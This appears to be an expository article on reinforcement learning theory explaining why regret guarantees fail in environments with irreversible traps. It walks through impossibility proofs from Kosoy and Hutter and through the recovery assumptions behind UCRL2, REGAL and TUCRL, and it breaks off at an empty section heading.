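# Irreversible Actions, Traps and the Limits of Regret Guarantees

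## Regret, environments and irreversible actions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with agents that act, observe the results and collect rewards. Much of its theory is about how well an agent can do in an environment it does not know beforehand. This is usually measured by regret, which is how much less reward the agent collects than one that knew the environment from the start. Many algorithms have been proven to have average regret that shrinks towards zero over time. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of these proofs assume, explicitly or implicitly, that the agent can recover from any error. One of their examples is a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash however well it drives afterwards.

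### The loop of action, observation and reward

At each time step, the learner picks an action from a finite list, the environment returns an observation, and the learner collects a reward, which we can take to be between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions and observations so far. An environment is a rule that takes a history and a new action and gives the probability of each possible observation. A policy is a rule that takes a history and gives the probability of each action. This definition of a policy already covers learning, because a policy that depends on the history can act differently after a bad experience.

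An environment and a policy together determine the probability of every sequence of events. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* uses the example of a bird facing three levers, which release seeds with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. If the bird flips a coin to choose between the first two levers, the probability that it starts by pressing the first and getting no seeds is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05.

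In general, an environment may respond to the entire history. A Markov decision process (MDP) is simpler because the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses MDPs with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state, a probability for each transition, and a reward for each state. This definition is restrictive mainly because the set of states is finite. Any environment becomes an MDP if we count whole histories as states, but then there are infinitely many states and the learner never meets the same one twice.

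The learner does not know which environment it is in. Before acting, it may assign a probability to each candidate environment, called a prior, and then update it by Bayes' rule. Suppose the bird thinks it equally likely that a lever gives seeds on 90% of presses or on 30%. If one press gives seeds, the probability that the rate is 90% rises from one half to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), which is three quarters.

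### Two ways to count regret

The first way to measure regret is to add up rewards over a fixed horizon of T steps. Total regret, R(T), is the expected total reward of the best policy for the true environment minus the learner's expected total reward. A learner has sublinear regret if R(T) grows more slowly than T, meaning that the average regret per step, R(T)/T, tends to zero. "Sublinear" and "vanishing on average" therefore describe the same property.

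Total regret may still grow without limit. If R(T) is T^(2/3), the learner loses 100 units of reward over 1,000 steps and 10,000 units over a million steps, but the average loss falls from 0.1 to 0.01 per step. If R(T) is a fixed fraction of T, the average loss per step stays constant.

The second way has no final step. It gives the reward at step n the weight γⁿ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so theorists usually multiply by (1 − γ) to keep the total between 0 and 1:

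> U = (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Normalized discounted regret is the best achievable expected value of U minus the learner's. The horizon corresponds to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99 and 1,000 when γ is 0.999. Because normalization turns a total into an average, the counterpart of sublinear regret is normalized regret that tends to zero as γ tends to 1. For example, Kosoy proves a bound on normalized regret proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4). Without normalization, the bound is proportional to (1 − γ)^(−3/4), which is sublinear because it is the horizon to the power 3/4.

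Any fixed number of early steps carries a share of the total weight that shrinks to zero as the horizon grows. A learner can use all of those steps for experiments and still have vanishing average regret, provided the experiments cause no lasting damage.

### Why trial and error works on a bandit

A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which each round's reward depends only on that round's action. The name comes from slot machines. With two actions, or arms, of unknown average payoff, the learner has to try both to find the better one, and each pull of the worse arm lowers the expected total payoff.

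*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) analyzes the simplest method, explore-first, which pulls each arm N times and then plays the arm with the highest average reward for all remaining rounds. The analysis balances the regret from exploring against the regret from committing to the wrong arm afterward.

- Exploration costs at most N, because only the N pulls of the worse arm lose anything, and each loses at most 1.
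- After N pulls, an arm's observed average lies within √(2 log T / N) of its true mean, except with probability at most 2/T⁴. If the worse arm nevertheless looks better, the two true means can differ by at most twice that margin. So a wrong choice costs at most 2√(2 log T / N) in each later round.

Total regret is then at most about N + 2T√(2 log T / N). A larger N raises the first term and lowers the second. The two terms are of the same order when N is about T^(2/3)(log T)^(1/3), and total regret is then of that order too. Misleading averages add little to expected regret, because they occur with probability of order 1/T⁴ and add at most T when they do.

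With this choice of N (and natural logarithms), the learner spends about 38% of its pulls exploring if it has 1,000 rounds, about 5% if it has a million, and about 0.5% if it has a billion. The loss from exploring becomes small relative to the whole run because a wrong pull wastes only one round and leaves both arms available with the same reward distributions as before.

Suppose instead that one arm jams the machine the first time it is pulled, and neither arm pays anything again. Explore-first is certain to jam the machine within the first N + 1 pulls and loses every round after that. Better statistics would not help, because the learner can discover the danger only by jamming the machine. Exploring at random, with decreasing frequency, would not help either if the learner never stops exploring entirely. Kosoy observes that algorithms designed for sublinear regret over sufficiently general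 classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### What counts as a trap

The word "trap" sometimes means a state that forces regret to grow linearly. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses it for an action with irrevocable consequences. Kosoy's paper also defines traps formally in terms of actions. In an MDP, Q(s, a, γ) is the highest normalized value the agent can still obtain if it takes action a in state s. The actions with the highest Q in the limit as γ tends to 1 do not enter traps. Any other action is a trap, because it reduces the value the agent can obtain in the long run.

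Kosoy's example has two states. In the first, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step and stays there as long as it takes action a. Action b leads to the second state, where the reward is 0 forever. In the first state, Q is 1 for action a and 1 − γ for action b, because the agent collects only one reward, with weight 1 − γ, before it moves to the second state. The value for b tends to 0 as γ tends to 1, so b is a trap.

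An action c that breaks something repairable might instead lead to ten steps without reward and then back to the first state. For γ near 1, its Q is roughly 1 − 10(1 − γ), which tends to 1, so c is not a trap. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* expresses this distinction through a series expansion, describing catastrophic actions as those that lose value "to zeroth order in the interest rate", where the interest rate is essentially 1 − γ. Action b changes the leading term of the expansion, while c changes only the next term.

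Q is an expected value, so an action can be a trap even if it doesn't make ruin certain. For example, an action with a one percent chance of ending all reward is a trap if another action offers the same prospects without that risk.

An irreversible action is a trap only if it closes off reward that the agent could otherwise have had. Suppose that every policy reaches, within some bounded time, a state with zero reward and no exit. As γ tends to 1, the Q of every action then tends to zero, so no action is a trap. The heat death of the universe may be such a state. It is bad and permanent, but no choice avoids it. Regret compares the learner with the best available policy, which ends up there too. An action that leads irreversibly to the best possible state is not a trap either, because it gives up nothing.

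All this depends on taking the horizon to infinity. Any real agent has a finite horizon, over which every action loses some share of the attainable value, large or small. The table adds a third mistake to the example, which takes 10,000 steps to repair.

| Discount factor γ | Horizon 1/(1 − γ) | Value lost, 10-step repair | Value lost, 10,000-step repair | Value lost, no repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
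| 0.9 | 10 | 59% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.5% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 99.99% |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 1% | over 99.99% |

In the limit, only the last column describes a trap. But for an agent with a horizon of 100 steps, the 10,000-step repair is as bad as permanent ruin, and even the ten-step repair loses nearly a tenth of the total value. We might call an action a trap if it loses a substantial share of the value, but the threshold is a matter of choice. Regret bounds reflect these differences in degree. Kosoy's bound contains a quantity that measures how much value a nonfatal error can lose, and the bound gets weaker as that quantity grows. In the ten-step example it is 10, roughly the number of steps the repair takes.

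### Learnable classes and known horizons

A learner does not know which environment it is in, so a guarantee for it has to cover a set of possible environments. Such a set is a learnable class if there is a single family of policies, one for each γ, whose normalized regret tends to zero in every environment of the set as γ tends to 1. The regret can tend to zero at different rates in different environments, and the learner need not identify its environment as long as it collects the reward.

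Every class of bandits is learnable, by the kind of argument just given. A countable class of environments is also learnable if every finite subset of it is. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves this by using learners for larger and larger finite subsets as γ rises, moving to the next subset only when γ is high enough for its learner to have small regret there. Each environment is eventually included, and from then on the regret in it falls towards zero.

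A class containing only one environment is always learnable, however many traps that environment has, because the family of policies can consist of the best policies for it. A class can be unlearnable when its environments require incompatible irreversible choices. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) notes that worst-case regret is linear in rich classes for this reason.

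The definition allows a different policy for each γ, so the policy can depend on how far ahead the learner has to plan. Explore-first also requires the horizon in advance, since N depends on T. *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Besson and Kaufmann, 2018) calls an algorithm *anytime* if it does not require the horizon. For bandits, not knowing the horizon makes little difference. Slivkins shows that a learner which explores at round t with a probability of roughly t^(−1/3), and otherwise plays the arm that looks best, matches the explore-first bound at every round. Another remedy is the doubling trick, which runs a known-horizon algorithm for, say, 1,000 rounds, restarts it for 2,000, then for 4,000, and so on. Besson and Kaufmann prove that restarts of this kind can preserve a regret bound of order √T but not one of order log T. (Roughly log T restarts, each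 with regret of up to order log T, can total roughly the square of log T.) The trick also requires the environment to be undamaged at each restart, as it always is in a bandit problem.

Outside bandits the gap can be much wider. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that even for a single environment, sublinear regret may be impossible for one fixed policy, although the environment is learnable. For example, suppose an agent can sign a contract only once. It earns nothing while it waits, and if it signs at round t, it earns 1 − 1/t in every later round. Over 10,000 rounds, the best time to sign is round 100, for a total of 9,801. Over a million rounds, it is round 1,000. An agent that knows its horizon can sign at the best round and have zero average regret. An agent that does not know its horizon must either sign at some round, say the tenth, and forgo a tenth of the attainable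 reward in the long run, or wait forever and earn nothing.

The contract needs infinitely many states because its terms keep improving. A single finite MDP, by contrast, always has a policy that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1, so an agent that knew the MDP could follow that policy without knowing the horizon.

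## Why no learner can succeed in every environment

Two finite MDPs are enough to defeat any learner that does not know which of them it faces. In the two-state example described earlier, action a keeps the reward of 1 per step coming and action b ends it forever. Kosoy pairs this example with a second environment in which the actions are swapped. We can call the environments "a-safe" and "b-safe", after the harmless action in each.

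### The proof for two environments

Before its first action, the learner has seen only the starting state, which looks the same in both environments. So the probability p that it plays action a first is the same in both, whatever method it uses.

The reward depends on the state, so the learner collects 1 at the first step whichever action it takes. Its first action affects the other T − 1 steps.

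- In a-safe, the best policy earns T. The learner plays b first with probability 1 − p and then earns nothing more, so its regret is at least (1 − p)(T − 1).
- In b-safe, the learner makes the fatal choice with probability p, so its regret is at least p(T − 1).

These two regrets sum to at least T − 1, so one of them is at least (T − 1)/2. For every T, the learner therefore loses about half or more of the attainable reward in some environment.

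The argument covers learners that randomize, since p can be anything from 0 to 1. A deterministic learner has p equal to 0 or 1 and loses all T − 1 units in one of the environments. A learner that tosses a fair coin, and then repeats its first action if it survives, has an expected regret of exactly (T − 1)/2 in both. No learner has a better worst case. This halves the worst-case expected regret, but in either environment half of the runs still lose all T − 1 units, while the rest lose nothing.

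With discounting, ruin after the first step reduces the normalized value by γ, so the normalized regrets in the two environments sum to at least γ. They cannot both tend to zero as γ tends to 1, so the pair is not a learnable class, and neither is any larger class that contains it, such as the class of all finite MDPs. Knowing the horizon does not help the learner, because the argument applies to each γ separately.

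The bound grows with the number of actions. Suppose only one of N actions is safe, and the class has one environment for each possible safe action. If the learner plays action i first with probability pᵢ, its regret in the environment where i is safe is at least (1 − pᵢ)(T − 1). The probabilities sum to 1, so the N regrets sum to at least (N − 1)(T − 1). The largest regret is at least the average, so it is at least (1 − 1/N)(T − 1). With ten actions, this is about 90% of the attainable reward.

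Even with two actions, the loss can be nearly total if the agent faces several such choices in a row. For example, an agent might have to pass through ten doors, each with two handles, one of them fatal. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible arrangements of the fatal handles. Any learner's chance of survival, averaged over these arrangements, is 1/1,024, so in at least one of them its expected loss is at least 1,023/1,024 of the reward beyond the tenth door.

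A learner can do well with many actions if it can recover from its mistakes. In the "OnlyOne" example from Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), one of N actions gives a reward of 1 and all others give 0, but the agent can keep trying. A learner that tries each action in turn makes at most N − 1 errors. With a thousand actions and a million steps, it loses less than 0.1% of the attainable reward. If the wrong actions are fatal instead, every learner loses about 99.9% of that reward in some environment.

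### Refusing to explore also fails

In Kosoy's pair, the learner has no harmless action that it can recognize in advance. A learner that does have such an action can still incur linear regret by always taking it.

Suppose a known action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step and changes nothing. An untried action leads permanently either to a state with reward 1 per step or to a state with reward 0. The learner plays the known action for k steps and then tries the other one.

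- If the untried action is good, the learner earns k/2 + (T − k). The best policy would have tried it at once and earned T, so the regret is k/2.
- If the untried action is bad, the learner earns k/2. The best policy would never have tried it and would have earned T/2, so the regret is (T − k)/2.

The two regrets sum to T/2 for every k, including k = T, where the learner never tries the action. If the learner chooses k at random, k has the same distribution in both environments, because the known action gives the same reward in both and no information about the other action. The expected regrets therefore also sum to T/2, so one of them is at least T/4. The table shows examples for a run of a million steps.

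| What the learner does | Regret if the untried action is good | Regret if it is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Tries it at once | 0 | 500,000 |
| Never tries it | 500,000 | 0 |
| Tosses a fair coin to choose between these | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Tries it halfway through | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Tries it with probability 1/1,000 at each step | about 500 | about 499,500 |

A learner that never tries the action never enters a trap, but it may lose half of the attainable reward, so avoiding traps is not enough for sublinear regret. Plaut and colleagues describe a dilemma in which the agent cannot neglect an unexplored action because it might lead to paradise, but cannot risk it because it might lead to disaster.

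### "Heaven and hell" in the literature

The argument goes back at least to Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), which introduced AIXI, an idealized agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. Hutter asked whether a single policy could come close to the best policy for each environment, up to a loss that becomes negligible over a long run. He showed that none can, using two environments in which the agent's first output "decides whether you go to heaven", with a reward of 1 forever, or to hell, with a reward of 0 forever. The output that leads to heaven in one environment leads to hell in the other. Hutter considered only deterministic policies here, and any such policy has a loss of T over T steps in one of the two environments.

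The 2007 text calls this the "HeavenHell example" and notes that both environments are MDPs. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), credits the example to Hutter's 2005 book, although the 2000 paper already contains it. Leike calculates that one of the two possible first actions has regret T in the first environment and 0 in the second, while the other has regret 0 in the first and T in the second. Leike concludes that the general reinforcement learning problem is not learnable.

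*Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) gives a version that also covers randomized learners. From the starting state, one action leads to state 1 and the other to state 2, and the agent then stays there forever. One of these states gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives 0. If both possibilities are equally likely, no algorithm has an expected regret below T/2, even if it knows everything else about the problem. The larger of two regrets is at least their average, so the worst-case regret is also at least T/2. The two environments here differ only in the states' rewards, whereas in Kosoy's version they differ only in where the actions lead.

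Later papers mostly treat the result as settled and use it to motivate an extra assumption. *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard et al., 2019) states that sublinear regret is provably impossible in general multichain MDPs, and so allows the learner to request outside information. Plaut and colleagues, who call the example the "Heaven or Hell" problem, say their method is not immune to it. They avoid it by giving the agent a mentor.

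### The three conditions behind the proof

The proof assumes that the learner gets no warning before it chooses, that it cannot undo its choice, and that both environments belong to the class. If any of these assumptions fails, learning may become possible.

Suppose first that a warning sign at the start points to the safe action 90% of the time. Following the sign gives a regret of 0.1(T − 1) in both environments. This is better than 0.5(T − 1) but still linear, and no learner can improve on it in the worst case. To see why, let p be the probability that the learner plays a in a-safe, and q the probability that it plays a in b-safe. The regrets sum to at least (1 − p + q)(T − 1). The sign points to a with probability 0.9 in a-safe and 0.1 in b-safe, so p and q can differ by at most 0.8. The sum is therefore at least 0.2(T − 1), and the regret in at least one environment is at least 0.1(T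 − 1).

So a single imperfect warning is not enough for sublinear regret, because the probability of error has to shrink as the horizon grows. The learner can achieve this if it is able to wait and take several independent readings. For a run of a million steps, 44 readings are enough to make the probability that the majority is wrong less than one in a million. Even if the learner loses a full step's reward on each reading, its total expected regret is below 45.

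The problem is even simpler if the zero-reward state returns the agent to the start after ten steps. The learner can then play a once, see what happens, and play the safe action from then on. Its regret is at most about ten in either environment, regardless of T.

The third condition fails if we remove b-safe from the class, since a class with only one environment is always learnable. The learner then needs no experience, because whoever chose the class supplied the knowledge that a is safe.

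We could also merge the pair into one environment, where a hidden fair coin toss at the start determines which action is safe. A learner in this environment has the same experience as one that faces Kosoy's pair at even odds, and half of its runs still end in ruin. But its regret can be zero, because even the best policy for this environment can't depend on the hidden toss and has an expected reward of only about T/2. So whether a fatal choice counts as regret depends on whether we treat the unknown fact as a difference between environments or as chance within one environment.

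### Why more computation or data does not help

More computing power would not help a learner tell Kosoy's two environments apart, because its observations before the decisive action are identical in both. The proof uses only the probability p, which is defined for every algorithm, including those that no computer could run, so it also applies to AIXI.

Hutter (2002) proves the same point more generally in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. The result concerns a finite or countable class of environments and a prior that gives positive weight to each one. If some policy's average reward converges to the optimum in every environment in the class, then so does the average reward of the Bayes-optimal policy, which maximizes expected reward under the prior.

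If some policy achieves sublinear regret in every environment of a finite class, the Bayes-optimal policy under equal prior weights does too. Suppose the class has N environments and some policy has regret of at most R in each. Then its regret averaged over the prior is also at most R, and the Bayes-optimal policy's average is no higher. Since regret is never negative, the Bayes-optimal policy's regret in any one environment is at most N times its average, or NR, which is sublinear if R is. So if the Bayes-optimal policy fails to achieve sublinear regret in some environment, no other policy can achieve it throughout the class, which makes learnability a property of the class.

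More data of the same kind does not help. In the second example, playing the known action a million times does not change the odds on the untried action. Data from elsewhere could help, such as a record of what happened to other agents that tried it, but this would be a form of warning, and the proof assumes there is none.

### Why optimism walks into traps

Many learning algorithms with proven regret bounds use the principle of "optimism in the face of uncertainty". As Osband and Van Roy describe it, such an algorithm keeps a set of plausible MDPs, which contains the true one with high probability given the data so far. It finds the MDP in this set that allows the highest long-run reward and follows the best policy for that MDP.

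This works well when mistakes are repairable. As long as the true MDP is in the set, the reward the algorithm predicts is at least as high as the best achievable reward, so its regret is at most the gap between the reward it predicts and the reward it gets. If the gap is large, the algorithm is collecting observations that contradict its predictions. These observations eventually eliminate the overly favorable MDPs, which helps the algorithm choose better actions later.

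Now consider the safe action that gives a reward of 1/2 and the untried action that leads to a reward of 1 forever or 0 forever. With no data on the untried action, the plausible set contains both possibilities. An optimistic algorithm assumes the favorable one and tries the action at the first step. If the action is bad, the algorithm learns this from a single visit, but it can no longer return to the safe action and loses T/2.

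An algorithm of this kind tries an unknown action even when it is very unlikely to be good. If the chance is only 1%, trying the action earns 0.01T on average, compared with 0.5T for the known action. But if the plausible set depends only on the data, it still includes the good case, because no observation has ruled it out.

Posterior sampling reaches the same outcome more slowly. It draws an environment at random from the learner's current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. At these odds, each draw has a 1 in 100 chance of being the good case. Playing the known action does not change the learner's beliefs, so over a long enough run the learner will almost certainly try the other action. This happens at about the hundredth draw on average, and it ruins the learner in 99 cases out of 100.

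Maillard and colleagues found that their algorithm, which can request information before committing itself, outperformed the optimistic algorithms UCRL and R-Max in some simple grid worlds. These examples were illustrative, so they do not show how often optimism would be fatal in practice.

Pure pessimism also fails to guarantee low regret. A learner that assumes the worst about every untried action keeps taking the known one, and loses T/2 if the untried action was good. Leike and colleagues describe the opposite problem in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. An agent that must eventually act optimally in every environment of a broad class has to explore all the traps, because they might contain large rewards.

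### Classes with traps can still be learnable

A class can still be learnable when every environment in it contains a trap. Suppose an infinite class of environments has three actions, a, b and c. In every environment, b ends all reward forever, while a and c give reward at fixed rates that the learner does not know. Because b is the trap in every environment, the learner can avoid it and achieve sublinear regret by running explore-first on a and c.

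*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) proposes methods for learning optimal policies in finite multichain MDPs when the learner knows in advance only the transition graph, which shows the states each action can lead to. The paper argues that essentially any real system with irrevocable decisions is multichain. One of its examples is descending a steep slope that may be impossible to climb again.

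A learner that knew the graph and which state gives reward could solve Kosoy's pair, because action a leads to different states in the two environments. Knowing the graph would not solve Osband and Van Roy's version, where both environments have the same graph and only the rewards differ. With a single run, the learner would still have a regret of about T/2 or more in one of them. The graph alone therefore cannot guarantee sublinear regret in every multichain MDP, but it might be enough to find the best policy if the learner can collect data from every region, for example in a simulator.

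Kosoy's paper is about tasks that a simulator does not capture well enough, such as controlling a spaceship or performing surgery. Kosoy argues that the learner then needs prior knowledge, and that this is less demanding than it sounds because people already have the knowledge needed for any task they can do. Getting that knowledge into the algorithm is harder, since much of it is complex, partly intuitive and hard to formalize.

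## The view that mistakes should be assumed repairable

The proof for two environments depends on a choice that the learner cannot undo. The most common response is to exclude environments with such choices from the class. This exclusion matters little for many tasks, since a taxi that takes a wrong turn can drive back and a player who loses a video game can start again. It lets theorists prove guarantees that hold in every environment that allows recovery, for a learner that initially knows little more than the number of states and actions. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) gave a well-known guarantee of this kind in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, and thought that interesting regret bounds probably require a limit on how long recovery takes.

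### Communicating MDPs and the diameter

An MDP is communicating if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. The agent may still enter a bad region, but it can always get out. Some earlier regret bounds covered only ergodic MDPs, in which every policy keeps returning to every state. Few real tasks are ergodic. For example, a robot that keeps driving into a wall stays at the wall, although it could turn around.

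In *REGAL*, Bartlett and Tewari (2012) use a slightly larger class, weakly communicating MDPs. These may also contain states that the agent eventually leaves irreversibly whatever it does, such as those in a machine's warm-up phase. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) states that every ergodic MDP is weakly communicating and every weakly communicating MDP is multichain.

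In a weakly communicating MDP, the best long-run average reward, ρ*, is the same from every state. Theorists therefore usually define regret after T steps as T·ρ* minus the reward the learner collects.

Jaksch and colleagues introduced the diameter, D, to measure how hard recovery is. D is the average number of steps the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that number is largest. In Kosoy's a-safe environment, D is infinite because no route leads back from the zero-reward state. If the agent had a one in ten chance of returning at each step, D would be 10.

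### How UCRL2 learns

UCRL2, the algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues, is a precise version of the optimistic method described earlier. It divides the run into episodes and repeats the same steps in each.

1. For every state and action, it computes the average reward so far and how often each next state followed.
2. It puts a margin of error around these estimates. After N tries of an action in a state, the margin for the reward is √(7 log(2SAt/δ) / 2N), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, t is the current step and δ is the accepted probability of failure. The margin for the transition probabilities, added up over all next states, is √(14 S log(2At/δ) / N). Every MDP within these margins counts as plausible.
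3. It finds the plausible MDP with the highest achievable average reward, and a policy that is nearly optimal for it. To do this it computes the value of each state over one step, two steps and so on. At each stage it shifts as much probability as the margin allows to the most valuable next state, and takes it away from the least valuable ones.
4. It follows this policy until it has used some action in some state as many times during the episode as in all earlier episodes together. Then it starts a new episode.

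The last rule keeps the number of episodes small. With two states and two actions, a run of a million steps has at most 83 episodes. Changing policies often would add regret, because the agent may first have to travel to a different part of the MDP each time.

Jaksch and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

> 34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ))

for every T above 1 and every starting state. The learner doesn't need to know D. Regret grows roughly as √T, so average regret tends to zero in every communicating MDP.

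They also prove that no learner can do much better. If S and A are at least 10, D is at least 20 log S / log A and T is at least D·S·A, then every algorithm has expected regret of at least 0.015·√(D·S·A·T) in some MDP of that size and diameter. In the MDPs they use for this proof, the agent moves back and forth between states with reward 0 and states with reward 1. A single action, which the learner must find among many, makes the move to a rewarding state slightly more likely. These moves are rare when D is large, so the learner gathers evidence slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper bound is √(D·S) times the lower one.

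The guarantee extends to MDPs that change a fixed number of times. If the diameter never exceeds D, restarting UCRL2 on a suitable schedule keeps regret to roughly order T^(2/3).

### Where the proof uses recovery

As described earlier, an optimistic algorithm's regret is at most the gap between its predicted and actual reward, as long as the true MDP is among the plausible ones. Part of the gap comes from errors in the estimated rewards, which are easy to bound, and the rest comes from errors in the estimated transitions. If the algorithm overestimates the probability of reaching a good state by one percentage point, it loses at most 1% of the difference in value between the best state and the worst.

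The ability to recover limits how much more one state can be worth than another over the same number of remaining steps. An agent in the worse state can travel to the better one in at most D steps on average, then act as if it had started there. It misses at most one unit of reward per step on the way, so the difference in value is at most D units.

The error in the estimated transition probabilities shrinks like √(S/N) as the number of tries N grows. Adding it up over T steps and all S·A state-action pairs gives about √S · √(S·A·T), or S·√(A·T). Multiplying by D gives the bound.

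If an agent cannot return from one state to another, the difference in value between them can be as large as the number of steps left. Even a small error about where an action leads could then make the agent lose a fixed share of the reward for the whole run, and total regret would no longer be sublinear.

### A million steps with two states

Mistakes in Kosoy's pair of environments become repairable if the zero-reward state returns the learner to the start with probability 1/D at each step. Both environments then have diameter D. The learner has no information about which action is safe, so its first choice is wrong with probability at least one half in one of the two environments. After a wrong choice it loses D steps on average, or fewer if the run ends first. If these two environments are the only ones it has to consider, it can avoid any further loss by storing the outcome of that choice.

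The table compares this unavoidable loss with the UCRL2 bound for a million steps, leaving out the constant 34 and the logarithm.

| Average escape time D | D·S·√(A·T) | Unavoidable loss in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28,000 | 5 |
| 100 | 283,000 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 million | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.8 billion | 316,000 |

The attainable reward is a million, so even this simplified bound guarantees nothing once D is above about 354. The full bound is much weaker. With δ at 5% and D = 10, it is 3.9 million, and it takes about 2.3 billion steps to fall below a tenth of the reward attainable in that time.

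Learning can succeed even when the bound is useless. At D = 1,000, the unavoidable loss in the example is only 0.05% of the reward. The UCRL2 bound is much larger than this loss, partly because it covers every MDP with two states, two actions and that diameter, and partly because the analysis is loose. But when the average escape takes a million steps, every learner loses about 32% of the attainable reward in one of the environments, compared with 50% if there is no escape. A slow enough escape acts much like a trap over a finite run, even in a communicating MDP, as with the 10,000-step repair earlier.

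### The bias span and unreachable states

The diameter depends even on journeys that the agent has no reason to make. Suppose the first state gives a reward of 0.9 per step and has a 1% chance at each step of leading to a second state, which gives a reward of 1 per step forever. The diameter is infinite because there is no way back to the first state. An agent that starts in the first state receives only about 10 units less in total than one that starts in the second, because it loses 0.1 per step for about 100 steps.

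Bartlett and Tewari give a similar example and measure this loss by the bias span. The bias of a state is the long-run advantage in total reward that an agent gets by starting there and acting optimally. The span is the largest difference in bias between two states, and it never exceeds D if rewards lie between 0 and 1. A finite span still rules out traps, because an agent in a trap falls further behind an agent outside it in total reward at every step.

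The REGAL algorithm considers the same kind of plausible MDPs as UCRL2 but subtracts a penalty for a large span from the average reward. It therefore gives less weight to possible states that would be excellent but very hard to reach. If the learner knows that the span is at most H, a version of the algorithm has regret of order H·S·√(A·T), up to logarithmic factors. REGAL's optimization problem was impractical to solve. *Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced SCAL, a relaxation of REGAL that can be run in practice but still needs to be given H.

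Bartlett and Tewari also proposed a version that needs no such number. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, report a major flaw in its proof. Their paper addresses the problem that programmers often define states that can never occur. In a standard taxi simulation, 100 of the 500 states are unreachable. UCRL2 assigns the maximum reward to a state it has never seen and a small positive probability to getting there, so it can keep looking for these states forever and have linear regret.

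Fruit and colleagues' remedy, TUCRL, temporarily assumes that an action can't lead from a given state to a new one once it has tried the action there more than about √(t/(S·A)) times without reaching one. With 500 states and six actions, the minimum at step one million is 20 tries. The threshold rises with t, so the algorithm later revisits the assumption. Its regret is of order √T and depends on the diameter of only the reachable part of the state space.

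In the taxi simulation, regret grew linearly for UCRL and sublinearly for TUCRL. Without the unreachable states, the two performed similarly. For this test, the researchers shrank the margins of error to a hundredth of their theoretical size, so the theorem does not strictly cover the algorithm they ran.

Fruit and colleagues assume that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach, although they describe TUCRL as working in any finite MDP, including multichain ones. In Kosoy's pair, the agent can reach the zero-reward state but cannot return from it, so the guarantee doesn't apply. TUCRL handles the separate problem of regions that the agent can never enter.

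Not knowing whether a state is reachable can increase regret even without traps. Fruit and colleagues consider a family of MDPs in which one action has an unknown probability ε of leading to a better state. If ε is positive, the best average reward is 1. If ε is 0, it is 1/2, and the agent should use the other action. When ε is positive, an efficient learner has to find the better state within a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε. Since ε may be very small, the learner has to keep testing the uncertain action as the run gets longer, and each test loses reward if ε is 0. Fruit and colleagues prove that when ε is 0, such a learner's regret cannot grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of steps, or any fixed power of that logarithm.

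### Resets and ready-made policies

Many results assume that the agent is reset to a starting state every H steps, so it needs no return route of its own. Plaut and colleagues treat resets and communicating MDPs as two forms of the assumption that every error is recoverable. Both have the same effect on regret, with H taking the place of D when there are resets. If Kosoy's environments are reset every 1,000 steps, a learner that chooses wrongly at first loses at most 999 units, then plays the safe action in every later episode. Its worst-case expected regret is about 500, however long the run is.

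In a communicating MDP, the agent can recover from a mistake through its own actions, while a reset has to come from outside. Resetting a simulated taxi takes almost no effort. After a real taxi crashes, somebody has to repair or replace the car, and no reset can undo a passenger's injuries.

Another approach gives the learner a set of complete policies, perhaps written by experts or learned on earlier tasks, so that it doesn't have to explore individual actions. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Policy Advice* (Azar, Lazaric and Brunskill, 2013) proposes an algorithm that runs whichever policy might still be the best, updates its estimate of that policy's average reward, and discards policies that perform too poorly. Its regret relative to the best policy in the set is of order √T, apart from slower-growing factors. The bound depends on the number of policies but not on the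 number of states or actions, which makes the method attractive for very large problems.

Each policy starts wherever the previous one stopped, so the method still needs mistakes to be recoverable. Azar and colleagues assume that the best policy in the set earns the same average reward from every state, and that no other policy earns more from any state. They call this assumption mild and state that it holds automatically if the set contains the optimal policy. That is true in a communicating MDP if the policy is optimal from every state. It fails in Kosoy's pair of environments. If the two policies are "always a" and "always b", the set contains an optimal policy for each environment, but neither policy earns anything after a fatal mistake. The learner would have to try both policies to compare them, and a single trial could end all reward.

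### Results from 2024 to 2026

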